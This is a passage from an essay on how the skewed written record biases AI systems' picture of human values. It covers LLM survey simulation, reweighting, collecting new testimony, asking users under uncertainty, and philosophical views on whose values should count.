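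Wei and Zhu tried this on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on millions of people. Conventional prediction models, trained on survey answers, increased the effective sample size by between 7% and 12% on average, while language models increased it by less than 3%. For the opinion survey, which had 3,544 respondents, a 3% increase is equivalent to about 100 more interviews. The gains were small because people's age, sex, job and income don't predict their opinions very well.

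The method also depends entirely on the sample being representative. Wei and Zhu point out that it does not correct for people who refuse to take part or cannot be reached. If only 1.4% of people respond, as in the *New York Times* poll that Dominitz and Manski examined, the sample has its own selection problem.

#### Tuning models to survey answers

Developers can train a model on survey results instead of correcting its predictions afterwards. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared both approaches on three American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four small models from 2024 and earlier, and either trained them on survey answers or prompted them with details about each respondent.

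Without correction, the estimates from these methods were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value. A model tuned on thousands of opinion questions did worst, mainly because it predicted people's calorie intake very poorly. Correcting the estimates with answers from 100 people reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%.

That result came mostly from the 100 people's answers. Adding the models' predictions increased the effective sample size by only 1% to 7% on average. When the researchers relied fully on the predictions before correcting them, the estimate was about a third less precise than one from the 100 answers alone. The better version weighted each prediction between 0 and 1 according to its quality, so that bad predictions counted for little. Krsteski and colleagues therefore recommend using most of a fixed number of human answers for correction rather than training.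 *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, a 2026 paper, considers how to divide a fixed number of answers among questions before anyone has answered them.

Much stronger models are also of limited use alone. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models could estimate the percentage of a population that would choose each answer to a survey question. It expressed each model's accuracy as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people you would have to survey to get an equally accurate estimate. On 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 had an effective sample size of 23 and GPT-6 Astra had one of 21. For a question that splits a population 60 to 40, a sample of 23 people is typically off by about ten percentage points.

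These results are evidence about whether a capable model can infer what missing people think. The best models do far better than a naive count of texts might, since the 10,000 writers in the earlier three-to-one example were worth only four people. But they do worst where the written record is thinnest. The best model was worth 49 people on 250 new polls, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, but only 13 to 17 on surveys of Africa and Latin America and on a global collection of questions.

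Combining all 16 models hardly helped, because they mostly made the same mistakes. Together they were as informative as 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Reward models may have a similar problem. *Reward Model Perspectives*, a 2025 paper, found that ranking demographic groups by how much they agreed with a reward model gave much the same order for every model it examined. Averaging several reward models would therefore probably preserve their shared preferences for some groups' opinions.

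Real answers helped much more than adding other models. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own, 39 when its prompt included the results of three other questions from the same poll, and about 50 when it included half of the poll's results. Adding twelve other models instead raised the figure by only 1.5.

The largest gain came in estimating the views of groups within the population. The best model's estimates were as informative as answers from 27 group members, or from 163 when the model was also given the national results. It seems to predict fairly well how groups differ from the national average, but it predicts the average itself less well. A developer with one good national survey could use this method to estimate the views of many smaller groups, at least in the United States. Bang and colleagues did not show that it works for groups about whom little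 text exists.

Models can also exaggerate how much a person's background determines their opinions. *Answering the persona, not the person*, a 2026 paper, gave models the profiles of real European survey respondents and had them answer as those people. The profiles explained about 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but about 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Applying the survey's weights made almost no difference. A developer could weight simulated widows to match their share of the population, but they would still agree with one another far more than real widows do.

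Post-training can also undo a successful correction. Sorensen found that the usual training to follow instructions makes models worse at matching the spread of people's answers. A developer should test the finished model against the survey, not only the version tuned to match it.

### Collecting what is missing

Reweighting cannot add text from people who left none, but researchers can still ask living people about their values. Developers have mostly chosen whoever was easiest to hire. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers on training language models with human feedback and related work. Almost all of those that used large language models relied on crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both. In at least 13, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing test questions or judging answers.

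PRISM, a 2024 dataset also led by Hannah Rose Kirk, was an attempt to do better. It contains ratings from about 1,500 people from 75 countries, along with their age, religion, education and other traits, which allowed Sana and colleagues to test their weights. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset, is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages from people in five countries.

Collecting more ratings does not necessarily bring in more kinds of people. PRISM recruited its participants through an online work platform and held its conversations mostly in English. People who have no internet connection, cannot read or speak only an unwritten language cannot contribute to such a dataset. People in prisons and old people's homes are also likely to be missing, as they are from the World Values Survey. So are people who could take part but distrust the company asking, and their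 values may well differ from those of people who accept.

Ratings also cover a narrow range of subjects. A participant who compares two chatbots' answers about a job interview reveals something about politeness and ambition, but probably nothing about what children owe their parents. Kamath and colleagues got annotators to mention what was absent from photographs by asking them to. Data collectors could likewise elicit values that people rarely write about by asking what everyone in a village takes for granted or what would shock the neighbours.

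Oral history can reach people who would never fill in a form. An interviewer can ask a retired farm labourer why he stayed in his village, and follow up if his first answer is merely polite. But the Charleston interviews show how much the answer can depend on who asks, so collectors should keep the recording, the questions and a note on the interviewer with every transcript. Where possible, they should also have two interviewers talk to some of the same people, so that a learner can measure directly how much the interviewer changes the testimony. Collectors also tend to choose good talkers with something unusual to tell, so an archive of interviews is not a random sample.

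For unwritten languages, collectors can have bilingual speakers translate the recordings, or they can train models directly on the audio. Translation produces ordinary text but adds the translator's judgement about words such as "duty" or "shame". In 2022 Meta demonstrated a system that translates spoken Hokkien, which has no widely used standard writing system, though its training used written Mandarin as an intermediate step. Hokkien has tens of millions of speakers, many of whom also read Chinese, so the task is much harder for a language with 2,000 speakers and no written relative.

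A few hundred interviews with randomly chosen people could serve as the sample a preference learner uses to correct for selection bias in the rest of its data. The same interviews would have little effect if a developer simply added them to a pretraining set of trillions of words.

### Asking and leaving room for doubt

A learner doesn't always need a good estimate of what a population values. If the person affected is present, it can ask.

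Suppose an assistant that manages a family's paperwork could apply for a place for the grandmother in an old people's home. Applying is worth 1 if the family wants this and costs 3 if they would be horrified. Asking first costs 0.2 in time and irritation. If p is the probability that the family wants the place, the expected values are:

- **apply without asking:** p − 3 × (1 − p)
- **ask, then apply if they say yes:** p − 0.2
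- **do nothing:** 0

Asking is best whenever p is between 20% and about 93%. The raw estimate of 62%, the reweighted 46% and the true 40% all lie in that range, so the assistant should ask no matter which one it uses. Selection bias does harm here only if it makes the assistant confident enough to stop asking.

A learner that bases its confidence on the amount of text will be overconfident, because more text of the same kind does not reduce the bias. For example, Morandi and Viswanathan repeated their main simulation 50 times with two of their models. The model that ignored the link between satisfaction and clicking produced 95% intervals that were typically about 6 points wide and never contained the true figure. The model with informed priors produced intervals that were about 40 points wide and always contained it. An interval that wide is imprecise, but it would at least give an assistant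 a reason to ask.

Reward models could account for uncertainty about preferences during training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 paper, recommends separating uncertainty due to real disagreement between people from uncertainty due to unreliable answers, such as those that change with the wording of the question. A developer can then make the model more cautious where the reward is uncertain. The same approach could cover preferences that the data barely represent, but the paper's proposed checks are designed to find inconsistent answers and would not detect that people are missing from the data.

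Asking also has drawbacks. People whose groups wrote little would have to answer more questions than people whose values the model can already predict, and they might reasonably get tired of it. Users may also give the answer they think the assistant expects. And many decisions affect people the assistant cannot ask, such as the grandmother if only her son uses it.

In those cases the assistant can leave the decision to a person, but that person may come from the same group that dominates the record. If it deferred to the provincial council on care for the elderly, it would get the council's view and again miss what the midwife wrote in her unpublished letter.

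To know when to ask or defer, a learner also has to recognise when people's views are missing from the record. It would need to track how many members of each group wrote about a subject, who else described them, and how many people were in a position to write. Counting texts about a group is not enough, since outsiders may have written most of them. Developers could supply some of this information from literacy figures and archives' descriptions of their collections. Without it, a model may take the absence of complaints about an old people's home as evidence that everyone there is happy.

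## Whether a representative record is the right target

The corrections in the last section all try to estimate a number, such as the 40% of a population who support some practice. Before choosing a correction, a developer has to decide whose values the number should describe and what counts as a value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel turns to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's choices into one. But the theory seems unable to settle whose views should count, how to measure them or how to combine them.

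### Counting everyone equally

The simplest view treats the skew of the written record as plain error:

1. An AI system that affects many people should take account of all their values.
2. Nobody's values count for more than anybody else's.
3. The written record gives some people far more weight than others, because of things like schooling and wealth.
4. Developers should therefore correct it until everyone has the same weight.

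Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual technical argument for adding up people's preferences, although they reject it. It relies on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the AI system and every person follow the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, and share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

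U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how highly the first person values outcome x, and w₁ is that person's weight. The theorem does not require equal weights, so a system that gave a prolific author a weight of 10 and people who never wrote a weight of zero would satisfy it. The case against the skew therefore depends on Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, which is that someone choosing without knowing which person they would turn out to be should treat every possibility as equally likely.

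Weighting everyone's judgements equally can let a large majority with little at stake overrule a few people with a lot at stake. If most raters miss antisemitic tropes, for example, a model trained on equally weighted judgements will probably cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might instead choose raters from the people a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

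Someone who believes in equal counting can reply that Harsanyi's formula adds up utilities, not votes. Suppose 950 townspeople mildly want the old people's home to lock its doors at six, and its 50 residents hate the idea. In a vote, 95% would support locking the doors. But if locking them is worth 1 to each townsperson and −30 to each resident, the total is 950 − 1,500, or −550, and the doors should stay open even though everyone has the same weight.

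This reply needs a scale on which one person's 30 is comparable with another person's 1. Text is a poor source for such a scale because how much people write depends on their ability to write as well as how strongly they feel. Online reviews show that people with strong feelings write more, but a resident who can no longer hold a pen will not write, however angry she is.

### Writing as a filter for considered views

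Some selection might improve the evidence. People often say things they would take back on reflection, but writing for strangers forces them to find reasons for their views and face criticism. If AI systems should follow people's considered values, published writing could be a better guide than quick answers to pollsters.

The idea that considered values matter most has plenty of support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe proposals to align AI with what people would want if they were better informed or had thought harder. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to averaging people's values because it means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

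It is much less clear that publication selects for wisdom. Carter argues in *Of Things Said and Unsaid* that powerful groups create most of the records that reach archives, and that people without authority can speak and still have no effect. A view may be easy to defend in print just because publishers and their readers already like it. A landlord who writes a careful justification for evicting his tenants has reflected mostly on how to justify the eviction.

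The best reply is to distinguish reflection from access to print. In an invented example, the half of the population that went to school wrote 90% of the texts.

| Group | Approve of smacking children, everyone | Approve, writers only |
|---|---|---|
| Went to school | 50% | 30% |
| Did not go to school | 60% | 40% |

Counting texts gives 31% approval, and counting everyone equally gives 55%. Someone who wanted the benefit of reflection without the effect of schooling would weight the two groups of writers equally, which gives 35%.

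Whether 35% is a better target than 55% depends on why fewer of the writers approve of smacking children. They may have thought harder about it, or people who smack their children may prefer not to say so in print. To find out, a developer could survey people, give them time to discuss the question, and then ask them again.

### The votes of the dead

People who are now dead wrote much of the written record. The English writer G. K. Chesterton argued in 1908 that they should still have a say, and he called tradition "the democracy of the dead". He reasoned that people who believe in democracy refuse to disqualify anyone because of the accident of birth, so they shouldn't disqualify people for being dead.

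Chesterton's argument supports old books less than it seems to, because he was defending legends and customs, which he thought most of a village had helped to make. He trusted these more than history books, which he joked were written by the one madman in the village.

The opposing view is that people have corrected some terrible moral mistakes, so older text is a poor guide. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, give the abolition of slavery as their example of moral progress. They worry about what they call value lock-in, in which AI systems learn the prejudices of the present and reinforce them in users, making the next such correction less likely.

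Slavery is a hard test for all of these views. Suppose 40% of a society is enslaved and opposes slavery, while 75% of free people support it and only free people write. The books would show 75% support, but only 45% of the whole population supports slavery. If every dead person had a vote, including those whom the law kept from learning to write, the count would no longer show a majority for slavery, and this result doesn't depend on any appeal to moral progress.

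But if only 10% of the society is enslaved, support for slavery is 67.5%, and counting everyone's views equally leads to endorsing it. To reject slavery in that case, a developer needs a further principle, such as giving much more weight to the people a practice harms most, or holding that some things are wrong however many people support them.

Even if writing favours considered views, those views can defend serious wrongs. In 1837 John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". His defence was deliberate and public, and it answered critics. Someone who values reflection could reply that Calhoun never had to persuade enslaved people. That is a good reason to reject his argument, but a test that considers whether a view could persuade the people it affects is much harder to apply, because the record contains few replies from enslaved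 people.

Qiu and colleagues use old text in another way, as evidence of how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to adapt two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model to each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of their time in three tests:

- **Follow:** an AI system receives evidence about each century's values in turn and has to keep up.
- **Predict:** the system scores more for matching the values of later centuries.
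- **Coevolve:** the system's answers also influence the simulated people, which shows whether it speeds up change or holds it back.

Scoring a system by how closely it matches the values of later centuries assumes that later values are better. The Atlantic slave trade grew from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, so change can also be for the worse. By the project's own counts, legal documents make up about two thirds of its text by length, so the trends it measures largely reflect courts and lawmakers. The historical models also began as modern ones and may have kept modern assumptions.

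Preferences collected from living people have a milder version of the same problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the preferences used in post-training are fixed when developers collect them, while users and the world keep changing. A model that stays in use for years will reflect the opinions its raters held when the data was collected.

It may help to distinguish treating a person's choice as evidence from treating it as a vote. The German baker in Rome who set aside 20 ducats for each of his brothers had a claim on what happened to that money after his death, but no comparable claim on how families today should divide an inheritance. His choice is still evidence of what people care about.

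### The right to stay out of the record

Carter argues that some people are missing from the record because they chose to be, whereas the views discussed so far treat every absence as a loss. Carter distinguishes "natural" silences, which people enter freely, from "unnatural" ones, which the powerful impose. In Carter's view, archivists should fight imposed silences, including the gaps that powerful people create to hide wrongdoing. They should invite everyone else into the record and accept that some will refuse.

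People can have good reasons to refuse to be recorded. Oral testimony may lose its meaning when an outsider writes it down, and it may serve the interviewer's purposes more than the speaker's. Governments have also used records against the communities they describe. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include a people's authority to control data about them. On this view, a developer who finds a gap in the record needs permission to fill it, even if filling it would make an estimate more accurate.

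Sherman, Morisson and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Absence*, add that some gaps can never be filled. They would prefer researchers to ask why something is absent rather than treat bias as a flaw that more data will fix. That is sound advice for colonial archives, since nobody can now interview the people whom officials ignored, but it is less helpful to a developer whose model will soon answer questions about those people's descendants.

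The strongest objection to staying silent, which Carter openly acknowledges, is that groups without records find it harder to pass on their history or to prove that someone wronged them. A language model will also still describe a community that refuses to take part, using whatever outsiders wrote about it. Russians had no say in how Anthropic's early model described Russian sexual morality.

A community that refuses to be recorded can partly avoid that drawback by still agreeing to be consulted. It might correct a model's description of its customs, for example, without handing over its stories. The developer could also have the model respond that it lacks information about what members of the community think.

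Leaving a small group's views blank adds little uncertainty to a national estimate. If 2% of a population refuses to take part and everyone else answers honestly, Manski's worst-case bounds are only two percentage points wide. Post-stratification would give a narrower estimate, but if only two members of a community of 500 had written something, it would count each of them as 250 people and use their views to represent the other 498, some of whom had deliberately said nothing.

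Chosen and imposed silence can be very hard to tell apart. Carter leaves the decision to archivists, after they investigate and discuss it with the group. A web crawler does neither, and the closest it comes is checking a site's robots.txt file. The site's owner may not belong to the community that the pages describe.

### Whether values are preferences at all

Most of these arguments assume that a person's values are preferences that someone could, in principle, count. The assumption is common in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

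Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this gets things the wrong way round, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that a ranking of options leaves out. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps, which can be applied to the widow who sold her cow and kept her piano:

1. **Evaluate.** She judges each option by several standards, such as income, music and loyalty to her husband's memory.
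2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these standards against each other as far as she can.
3. **Decide.** She sells the cow.

The second step can fail because a person may have no single utility for a developer to put into Harsanyi's sum. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they would risk severe poverty and a rich country with no political freedom may find neither option better, without thinking them equal.

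Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that raters in post-training mostly don't report their own preferences. Developers ask whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so the raters are judging how well it meets a standard. They conclude that preferences are useful evidence about values but the wrong target, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant. In their view, everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards.

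This would change what a good corpus looks like. A negotiator needs to know every serious objection to a proposed standard, and one clear statement of each may be enough. Missing groups would still matter a great deal, but getting the proportions right would matter much less. This goal is close to the linguists' aim of covering the full range of a language.

People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few standards is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and that people whose systems barely affect each other can use different standards. They also suggest that a system could follow standards that people *would* agree to. But the system would have to predict what absent people would accept, and if it did so from the written record, the selection problem would return.

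### Asking people what matters to them

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect values directly. They define a value as a standard people use to make choices and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might ask whether it is open, which is a practical concern, and whether they can talk intimately there, which expresses a value.

They tested their method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant considered one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice.

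1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in answering, and wrote the result on a "values card".
2. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's.
3. Other participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
4. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting map, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.
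5. They ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly.

A value can therefore win even if few people start with it. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "informed autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, informed autonomy rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The PageRank result is encouraging, although it covers only one value on one question.

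About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. But feeling well represented doesn't show that the graph is right. GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, and because it learned from the written record, it may have made some changes of mind sound wiser than others. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. One check would be to write a story in each direction for every pair of values and see whether participants endorse both.

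The method also depends on who takes part. A majority of participants has to approve each arrow, so a different group could produce a different graph. The researchers do not yet know how well it would work in countries such as Nigeria or China, and they accept that it cannot resolve conflicts in which one side has to lose.

### What each view would have a developer do

None of these views supports using texts in whatever proportions they happen to survive. They recommend different remedies, however.

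| View | Reweight existing text? | Collect new testimony? | Use of old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | Yes, to match the target population | Yes, from a random sample | Only if the target includes the dead |
| Writing favours considered views | Between groups with unequal access to print, but not within them | Yes, after people have had time to think | Keep arguments that have faced real criticism |
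| The dead have a vote | Yes, to match the population of each period | Yes, especially oral tradition | Keep it, and look for people it left out |
| Morals improve over time | Yes, by date | Yes, repeatedly | Evidence of how values change |
| People may stay unrecorded | Not if a few members would then speak for those who refused | By invitation only | Withhold it where a community has good reason to ask |
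| Standards come from negotiation | Rarely, since range matters more than proportion | Yes, from everyone with a stake | A source of reasons and objections |
| Values come from interviews | No, but the participants must be representative | Yes, about particular choices | Little, except through the interviewing model |
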